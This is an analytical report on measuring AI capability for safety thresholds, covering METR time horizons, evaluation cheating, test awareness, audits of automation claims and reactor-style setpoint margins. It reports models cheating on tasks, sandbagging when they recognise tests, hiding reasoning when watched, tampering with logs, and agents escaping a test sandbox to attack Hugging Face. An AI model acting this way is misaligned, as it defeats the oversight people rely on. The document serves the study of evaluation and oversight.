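METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. The version of the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours.

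METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Staff try the model on a small practice set, fix failures unrelated to its ability, and run it six times on each task in the main set. Software scores the runs, and reviewers check any that look like cheating.

Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

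odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4) and 20% of 16-hour tasks (odds of 1/4). The curve through those two points has *k* = 1 and *h* = 4 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, put leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes.

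A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon (90 minutes to three hours), always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Where the tasks run out

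The curve is only reliable if the suite contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. Suppose a better model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, so its horizon is 16 hours. If it succeeded at 60% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the same formula would give 50 hours. Ten percentage points is about three of METR's 31 longest tasks, so three lucky results could triple the estimate. METR's real fit uses every task and is less fragile than this, but it has the same problem at the top of the range.

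In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For Claude Mythos Preview, which came next, METR estimated "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was the most it could measure without new tasks, and it now warns that any estimate above 16 hours on that task suite is unreliable.

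METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues published the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, though a second-hand "about a week" could easily mean 30 or 50.

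### A halt at two months

The critic who objected to OpenAI's fivefold test suggests a simpler rule, under which a company would halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% horizon has passed two months. This is clearer than "generational improvement". Two months is about how long a good researcher might need, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary but thinks a concrete commitment matters more.

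Two months is about 334 working hours, or 4.4 doublings beyond 16 hours, so METR's tasks of spring 2026 could not have shown whether a model had reached a two-month time horizon. To measure a horizon near 334 hours, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Having three people attempt each of 30 two-month tasks would take about 15 years of human work. METR can use expert estimates of how long the tasks take instead, but those estimates will also have errors.

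If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, a two-month horizon is about three doublings away, which would take 11 months at the latest rate. With tests every three months and six months of preparation, the warning line would be about 59 hours. A model on the same trend would pass that roughly two months after Astra's release in September 2026. Anyone who wanted this rule would need to have started preparing by November, though that estimate could be wrong by months in either direction.

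### Three answers for one model

The scoring rule can matter more than anything the model does. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

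| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Time until two months, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 18 months |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 8 months |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | About a month at most |

Sol is far below the 59-hour warning line under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The top of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust.

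METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for a public chart, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. The rule probably underestimates ability, though, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting every cheat as a success overestimates ability. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

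When a measurement is used as a trigger, it is best to fix the bugs and run the tasks again. If there is no time, the tester should report both ends of the range, and the developer should assume the higher one is correct until someone shows otherwise. This would produce false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to train models that cheat less.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not at OpenAI's Critical level. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which made a sudden leap unlikely. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it is less reassuring as a way to run a trigger, which exists partly to catch a model that departs from the trend.

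### How long is a two-month task?

Even without cheating, the horizon depends on the people METR timed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

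The doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast horizons grow. This stability helps with forecasting but not much with a two-month trigger, which depends on the length of the horizon itself. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

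Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is small and biased, and that the tasks are so artificial that the graph shows almost nothing about real work. METR itself lists many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. They have answers that software can check, involve no other people, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR also says its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

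Recent figures from inside the companies suggest that agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the smaller ratio also held at 50% success, a two-month horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about ten hours of real research. The reason for choosing two months would then no longer hold, because a model that reached that threshold might still be far from able to write a conference paper.

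That would make the rule too strict for its stated purpose, but Witkin goes too far in saying that the graph shows almost nothing. OpenAI's real tasks also got longer during 2026, though they started from a much lower level. A trigger could use METR's scale as long as whoever set the number knew that it did not measure ordinary working hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons, so a horizon for software would be a poor trigger for biology.

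*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus, argues for calm on the grounds that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. This is also a practical reason to base a trigger on the 80% horizon, which would have stayed measurable for longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks at the time. A 99% horizon would not work, because METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

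### Broken questions and better software

Broken tasks are common enough to affect a trigger. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 or so problems are about 16% of the benchmark. A model that could fix every bug might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and a trigger at 90% might never fire. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

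Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. An outside body that runs a trigger should expect to find errors like these after it has published results, so it needs a rule for what happens when a correction moves an old model across the threshold.

Another source of error is the harness, the software around the model that manages its memory and tools (METR's scaffold is one example). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the standard harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A trigger set at 80% would have fired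 only with the second harness.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but a danger threshold should use the higher score. For the same reason, METR wants testers to give a model the best tools they can find. Those tools should include any harness the developer has built for itself.

Testers who don't look for the best set-up will underestimate what models can do. The ShellBench researchers tested the same models on everyday office and household tasks in several software environments. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one and 38.1% in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. A tester who tried only the second would have missed about a third of the model's successes. The model's odds of success were twice as high in the first environment, which would double its horizon on a time-horizon curve with *k* = 1. The researchers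 also found that the environment mattered more for stronger models, so poor elicitation may cause larger errors as models approach a threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

During pre-release tests, Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice on problems such as AI risk. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less reasoning. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

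Awareness of being tested most undermines tests of whether a model behaves well, because a model that behaves well only during tests gets the same results as one that always does. It affects capability tests only if the model also deliberately underperforms. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models doing this when the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. Astra's awareness figure is not evidence that it deliberately underperformed.

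The error could be large, though. Suppose a model can do 70% of the tasks in a test, but recognises half of those as test tasks and fails them on purpose. It would score 35%, and a trigger set at 50% would not fire. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, but Volkswagen had designed them to do so, whereas an AI company might not know that its model was failing on purpose.

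Deliberate underperformance can only lower a score, so a high score is still good evidence of capability once reviewers have checked it for cheating. A low score from a model that recognises tests is much weaker evidence than it used to be. This would most reduce the reliability of triggers that require proof of danger, because the model might have hidden that proof by underperforming. If a trigger instead requires the developer to rule out danger, such a low score would not count as a result.

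Access to a model's reasoning helps outside testers, as long as the reasoning is honest. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents. METR could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may only have learned to hide it. An outside tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out, because more tests before release could not settle the question.

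### Asking experts to judge the work

Automatic scoring can test whether code runs, but it gives little information about whether a research idea was worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

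This is closer than a coding benchmark to what a threshold on automated research is about, and because the work is unpublished, models are unlikely to have seen the answers. But two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge the work harshly when someone else answers their own question. A larger study could mix human and AI papers and hide which were which.

METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

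Models show signs of getting better at deciding what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The choice of moments and the use of Claude as judge both favor the models, but they applied to both models tested, so the rise is more informative than either figure.

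People disagree about how reassuring these failures of judgement are. If good research depends on choosing the right question, models that cannot do this will remain assistants. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models are already good at this kind of work. On this view, a model could fail every test of judgement and still speed up research a great deal, as METR's finding of a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic suggests. Tests of a model's judgement are therefore a good basis for a threshold on replacing researchers, but a poor way to rule out an acceleration in research.

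### How good a measure has to be

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. Plenty of evidence supports him, including that Sol's time horizon could be 11 hours or 270 hours and that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the choice of software.

The reply is that a coarse limit needs only a coarse measure. Suppose the limit is 334 hours and an estimate could be wrong by a factor of five either way. A model measured at 10 hours is then somewhere between 2 and 50, safely below the limit. A model measured at 100 hours could be anywhere from 20 to 500, so the test doesn't show whether it is over the limit. Once the estimate reaches about 67 hours, a cautious regulator has to act as though the model might be over.

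A factor of five equals about eight months of progress at the latest rate. Acting eight months early is a minor drawback if the limit is meant to prevent models from becoming several years more capable before governments have prepared. But the measure is too coarse for a limit meant to distinguish a company whose research runs at 1.9 times its old pace from one whose research runs at twice its old pace.

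In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The evidence was good enough to judge the overall danger but not to determine whether the models had crossed that threshold.

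Lambert is right about precise lines near the frontier, but limits don't have to wait for better science, because a limit can be set low enough to allow for measurement error. A lower limit restricts companies more, and the companies it restricts have the most to gain from better measurement.

### What access outside testers have had

METR tested Sol over the internet rather than from inside OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR the final version and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. A time-horizon test usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take only about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspected cheating.

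METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had accepted similar terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says the review did not change any of its conclusions about Sol. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

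According to Infobae, Anthropic gave METR far more information for its eleven-week study of research acceleration, including data on training and computing power. Anthropic could redact material, and in return METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

No rule requires anyone to arrange even this much outside measurement. The critic who proposed the two-month threshold points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside testers for biological and cyber risks but none for AI self-improvement. METR's public tracker also had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A law that stopped training at a two-month horizon would first have to make someone responsible for measuring it.

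## Checking a company's automation figures from outside

An outside tester can run a model and score it, but nobody outside Anthropic could observe how its staff and Claude divided their work. To check the claim that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D last August, an auditor would need Anthropic's own records and would have to find out whether the company had omitted or falsified anything. The auditor would also have to look for errors in both directions, because a company may gain from a figure that is too high or too low.

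### The records behind the figure

An auditor who wanted to recompute the share would ask for these records:

| Record | Who holds it | How it could mislead | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code history | The company, sometimes a hosting firm too | Staff submit an agent's code under their own names | Agent logs from the same hours |
| Agent logs | The company | Some agents run on a system that keeps no logs, or someone deletes entries | Spending on the chips that run the agents |
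| Compute allocation | The company and its cloud suppliers | Research jobs carry a customer-service label | Cloud bills and the volume of customer traffic |
| Staff time records | The company and its employees | People guess, or write down what their managers want | Calendars and private interviews |
| Rating instructions | The team that runs the index | The company changes the wording or the rating model between two months | The same old items, rated with both versions |

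Most of these checks work because it is hard to falsify two separate records consistently. Suppose the logs show 30,000 agents running at once, the figure Anthropic gave for its most-used internal platform, but the company is paying for enough computing to run 45,000. A third of the agents' activity is missing from the logs. It may be on another platform, in which case the auditor can ask to see it. Cloud bills are especially useful because the supplier keeps its own copy and wants to be paid in full. A company that owns its data centres has no such bill, and its electricity bill is a much cruder substitute.

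Agent logs are probably the most informative of the five. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate results, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. But agents might tamper with the logs. In a post of 6 October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. An auditor should give more weight to logs stored where the agents cannot change them.

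Figures based on employees' estimates are weaker. According to Infobae, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain in Slack polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's sample size, framing and choice of questions, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

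METR has since seen a good part of what an audit would need. According to the list Mowshowitz quotes, METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic had access to lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to code), spending on agents over time, headcount, training compute, surveys by team and about 15 staff interviews. The list does not include time records or the instructions for rating the automation index. Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. That was reasonable for a joint research project, but an auditor checking the 26% should choose the sample without the company's help.

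### An audit of the 26%

Suppose the auditor has a complete list of August's work items and draws 200 at random. Independent raters grade each one on the scale Anthropic used, without seeing Claude's ratings, and judge that Claude led 52 of them. The auditor's figure is then also 26%. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* items is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here is 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 20% to 32%. A larger sample narrows it slowly. With 1,000 items the margin is 2.7 points either way, and getting it down to one point would take about 7,400.

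Counting every item equally is wrong if the share is meant to measure hours of work. Suppose 180 of the 200 sampled items would each take a person one hour and the other 20 would take 20 hours each. The long items then contain 69% of the work, so the result depends mostly on how the raters grade those 20. The sample is only as precise as one of about 41 equal items, and the margin of error grows to 13 points. The auditor can avoid this by giving longer items a proportionally higher chance of selection, but that requires estimating the length of every item on the list.

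Disagreement between raters could matter more than either problem. If an engineer gives an agent a page of instructions and corrects it twice, one rater could decide that the AI led the task and another that it only collaborated. A sample that matched Anthropic's figures would contain about 52 items that Claude led and about 128 on which it collaborated. A strict rater who counted one in five of the led items as collaboration would get an AI-led share of 21%, while a lenient rater who counted one in five of the collaborative items as led would get 39%. Sampling error widens that range to between 15% and 46%.

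The raters would have to agree on how to classify borderline examples before they started, because a bigger sample would not resolve their disagreements. If they still differed, the auditor should publish both the strict and lenient figures.

Even that wide range would show that a 50% trigger had not been reached, but not whether the company was above or below a limit of 25% or 30%. The audit would also confirm the growth since February, when Anthropic put the share below 1%. A sample of 200 items from February should contain about two led items at most, compared with 52 in August, and disagreement between raters could not plausibly account for the difference. The raters should grade both months' items mixed together, with the dates removed, so that they apply the same standards to both.

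Random sampling also cannot detect work that is missing from the list. If a fifth of the research left no record and people did all of it, the true share is 21%. To look for gaps, the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as a day of heavy chip use or an improvement in a model, and check whether the list contains the work that produced it. Financial auditors do the same when they check whether a delivery or a bank payment appears in the accounts.

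### What METR reconstructed from the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how much outsiders can learn from agents' records. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the company's systems. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

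Inferring a motive from 70,000 messages and files is harder than deciding whether an agent or an engineer led a task. But METR knew which days to look at and what had gone wrong, whereas someone auditing an automation share has to cover a month of ordinary work with nothing to show which moments matter.

Logs are also useless until somebody reads them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

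### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, citing the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wants evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

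Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

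Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but similar publication rights, and those in the lowest will do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

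OpenAI promised to match the commitment, but the outside work it has allowed so far seems narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise helps an auditor judge how far to trust OpenAI's monitoring, but it doesn't check any automation figure. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, months before anyone was embedded there.

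Zvi Mowshowitz praised the commitments but complained that the companies are not providing the full access they promised. He argues that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. That fairly describes Anthropic's exclusions, but they matter less for checking an automation share than for other questions. An auditor can work out who led a task without knowing the model's architecture, but might need to know it to judge whether research is about to speed up.

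The limits on publication are a bigger problem for an audit. Reuters reported in the week of the METR announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR had proposed the day before the announcement that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, so an evaluator might see exactly how the company divides its chips but be able to publish only a conclusion.

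In the acceleration study, for example, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outside readers have very little to check that estimate against.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and its past reviews give them some reason to, because it has not always agreed with Anthropic. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, after METR had seen drafts with and without redactions. METR rejected the argument of the February 2026 report and later found that the August one understated the acceleration.

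KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But the companies still choose who reviews them, and an evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators could be blunter if a regulator chose them, or at least had to approve their removal.

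In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. He says that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This seems too pessimistic for checking an automation share, because a small team can check a large company by sampling its work. If two raters each spent two hours on each of 200 items, the job would take 800 hours, or a little over three weeks for six people. Krell's objection is much stronger for rare events. If one work item in 1,000 involved sabotage, a random sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including any such item.

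More evaluators would also mean more people who could leak a company's secrets or have them stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but companies still have some reason to be cautious.

### What governments ask companies to report

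California, New York and the European Union all have reporting rules for the most capable models, but none requires developers to report an automation share. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Automated research is one such use, but a developer can describe its risks without saying how much of the research AI does. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the computing power and energy used to train a model, which would help to check the compute records but would not show whether people or AI did the work.

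The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor could examine a company's automation share under that pledge, but the reported terms do not include such a check.

In a September 2026 paper, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in calling for companies to report indicators of AI development to governments. Chan and colleagues suggest four measures for confidential reporting: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The four measures do not include a direct count of the work done by AI. Leaving it out is sensible for a first reporting rule, since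 accounts and chip allocations are easier to check than judgements about who led a task.

They also suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but could hide a high share at a single company, which a trigger is meant to detect. If four of five equally sized companies each had an automation share of 20% and the fifth had reached 60%, the average would be 28%.

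In a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist and Khan ask Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. Whistleblowers are a useful check on all five records in the table. A manager can quietly relabel research jobs, but several engineers would probably notice, and they are more likely to report it if the law protects them.

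In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that legislation require independently audited risk assessments and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He complains that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real".

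If a law asked only for a percentage, the government would have no way to test the number a company sent. A better law would require companies to keep the underlying records for a couple of years, in a form that neither staff nor AI agents can alter, and to let an auditor choose which records to sample. The government could decide later which automation share to calculate.

### Checking without the company's help

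Companies in other countries may refuse to admit auditors, so governments also want ways to monitor them from a distance. Data centres are hard to hide because satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and their power supply indicates roughly how many chips they hold. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site can run about 50,000 chips. Sales records provide another way to count chips. IFP recommends that the American government track where American chips are sold and that its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation.

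Automation figures are hard to check from outside because a data centre doing research looks much like one serving customers. A very large training run might stand out, because thousands of chips work in step and the site's power use can rise and fall with them. Automated research is less distinctive because much of it consists of agents that read, write code and run small experiments. An agent improving Claude may use the same model and the same kind of chips as one writing software for a bank.

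An outsider could try to estimate how many chips a company uses for research by subtracting the number serving customers from the total. If the company seems to have 500,000 chips and its revenue suggests that it needs 300,000 for customers, that leaves 200,000 for research. With standard errors of 20% on the total and 30% on the customers' part, the error on the remainder is about 135,000 chips, and the 95% interval runs from zero to more than 460,000. This is less precise than the disputed seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. The estimate would also include chips used for experiments that people had designed and run themselves.

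Hiring is another clue. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could feasibly estimate a company's researcher headcount from public sources. If the company's models started improving twice as fast while its research staff stayed the same size, automation could be the reason, but so could a large purchase of chips. Job adverts might also show that a company wants people to supervise agents rather than write code, but companies can word adverts however they like.

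Released models are the easiest evidence to get, but they lag behind the models a company has internally. The Indian Express reports that METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. Someone who tracked only public releases could have been about four months behind by the time METR published. If progress were twice as fast as before, those four months would bring as much progress as eight months at the old rate.

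IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, to lead a consortium with industry to develop better verification technology. The consortium would set up hardware for testing the technology and coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. It could eventually let outsiders confirm what a company's chips are doing without seeing the company's secrets. The technology would be more useful for enforcing a compute cap than for measuring an automation share, because a record of the programs a chip has run does not show whether a person or an agent thought of the experiment.

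## Reactor limits and nuclear test yields: thresholds defined with measurement error in view

American reactor licences and the 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests both set limits on quantities that nobody could measure exactly. Reactor engineers calculate how wrong their instruments could be and set the automatic shutdown at least that far below the limit. The treaty's negotiators had not agreed on how large the error could be when measuring a Soviet explosion from abroad. The American and Soviet governments argued about that error until 1988, when each let the other measure one of its tests on site.

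### What a reactor licence fixes in advance

The federal rule on reactor licences, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), requires every licence to include safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic protective equipment must be set to act early enough to keep the reactor from exceeding a safety limit.

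The licence also includes limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum capability that important equipment must have while the reactor runs. The NRC uses them mainly to preserve redundancy, so that no single failure disables a safety system. When equipment falls short, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy listed in the licence.

The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a model set of specifications for one family of reactors, gives the example of a failed pump. Staff have seven days to repair it. If they miss that deadline, they must have the reactor in Mode 3 (shut down but still hot) within six hours and in Mode 5 (cold) within 36. If a second pump fails before the first is repaired, the first pump's seven-day limit keeps running, and a default rule for situations without a listed remedy also applies. A draft by TSTF, an industry task force on these specifications,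 quotes the default rule as giving staff one hour to start shutting down and seven hours to reach Mode 3.

Staff may extend most test intervals by 25%, and plants with an approved risk calculation can extend some repair deadlines to as long as 30 days. The NRC warns that an operator could alternate between different failures so that no single deadline ever passed, and it requires plants to limit the total time. A company with several AI safeguards could avoid its deadlines in the same way by letting a different safeguard lapse each month.

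### From the analytical limit to the trip setting

An operator derives a trip setting by starting from the analytical limit, the value at which the safety analysis assumes that protection will act, and subtracting the instrument's uncertainty and usually a further margin. Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) shows the calculation for a plant in Virginia that shuts down automatically if the pressure in its cooling system gets too high.

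| Level | Pressure |
|---|---|
| Analytical limit | 2,391.3 |
| Highest permissible setting, after subtracting 20.9 for uncertainty | 2,370.4 |
| Actual trip setting | 2,360 |
| Top of the normal operating range | 2,260 |
| Normal pressure | 2,235 |

The 20.9 psi combines errors from many sources. Those that routine tests of the electronics do not cover, mostly in the sensor, come to 19.11 psi, and those that the tests do cover come to 8.29 psi. Independent errors are unlikely all to be large in the same direction, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root:

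√(19.11² + 8.29²) ≈ 20.8

Dominion's figure is slightly higher, presumably because of rounding. Simply adding the two errors would give 27.4 psi, and the actual setting would still be low enough.

NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard for estimating each random error. The estimate must cover the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. If engineers have too little data for that, they must use a bound and document the reasons for it.

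The guide also describes a long-running discussion about drift, the slow change in an instrument's reading between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer allows for drift of 0.25% every six months, and the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. If the drift always goes the same way, the total is 1%. If each six-month period is independent, the square-root method gives 0.5%. Assuming independence halves the allowance, much as it changed the value of a second AI test. The AI warning line described earlier has a similar structure, with growth in the model's ability between tests in place of drift.

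Part of the gap between the limit and the setting is still a matter of judgement. In an example from Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), the analytical limit is 1,047 psi and the uncertainty is 31.4 psi. The company subtracts the uncertainty and a further 55 psi margin based on engineering judgement, which gives a setting of 960.6 psi. An outsider can disagree with the 55 psi margin, but can see exactly where it enters the calculation.

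Under the same method, staff have to investigate a setting that has moved too far in either direction. A shift that would make the trip happen unexpectedly early is safe for the moment, but it shows that the instrument is not behaving as its designers assumed. AI testers could likewise investigate an unexpectedly low score, which may mean the test has stopped working.

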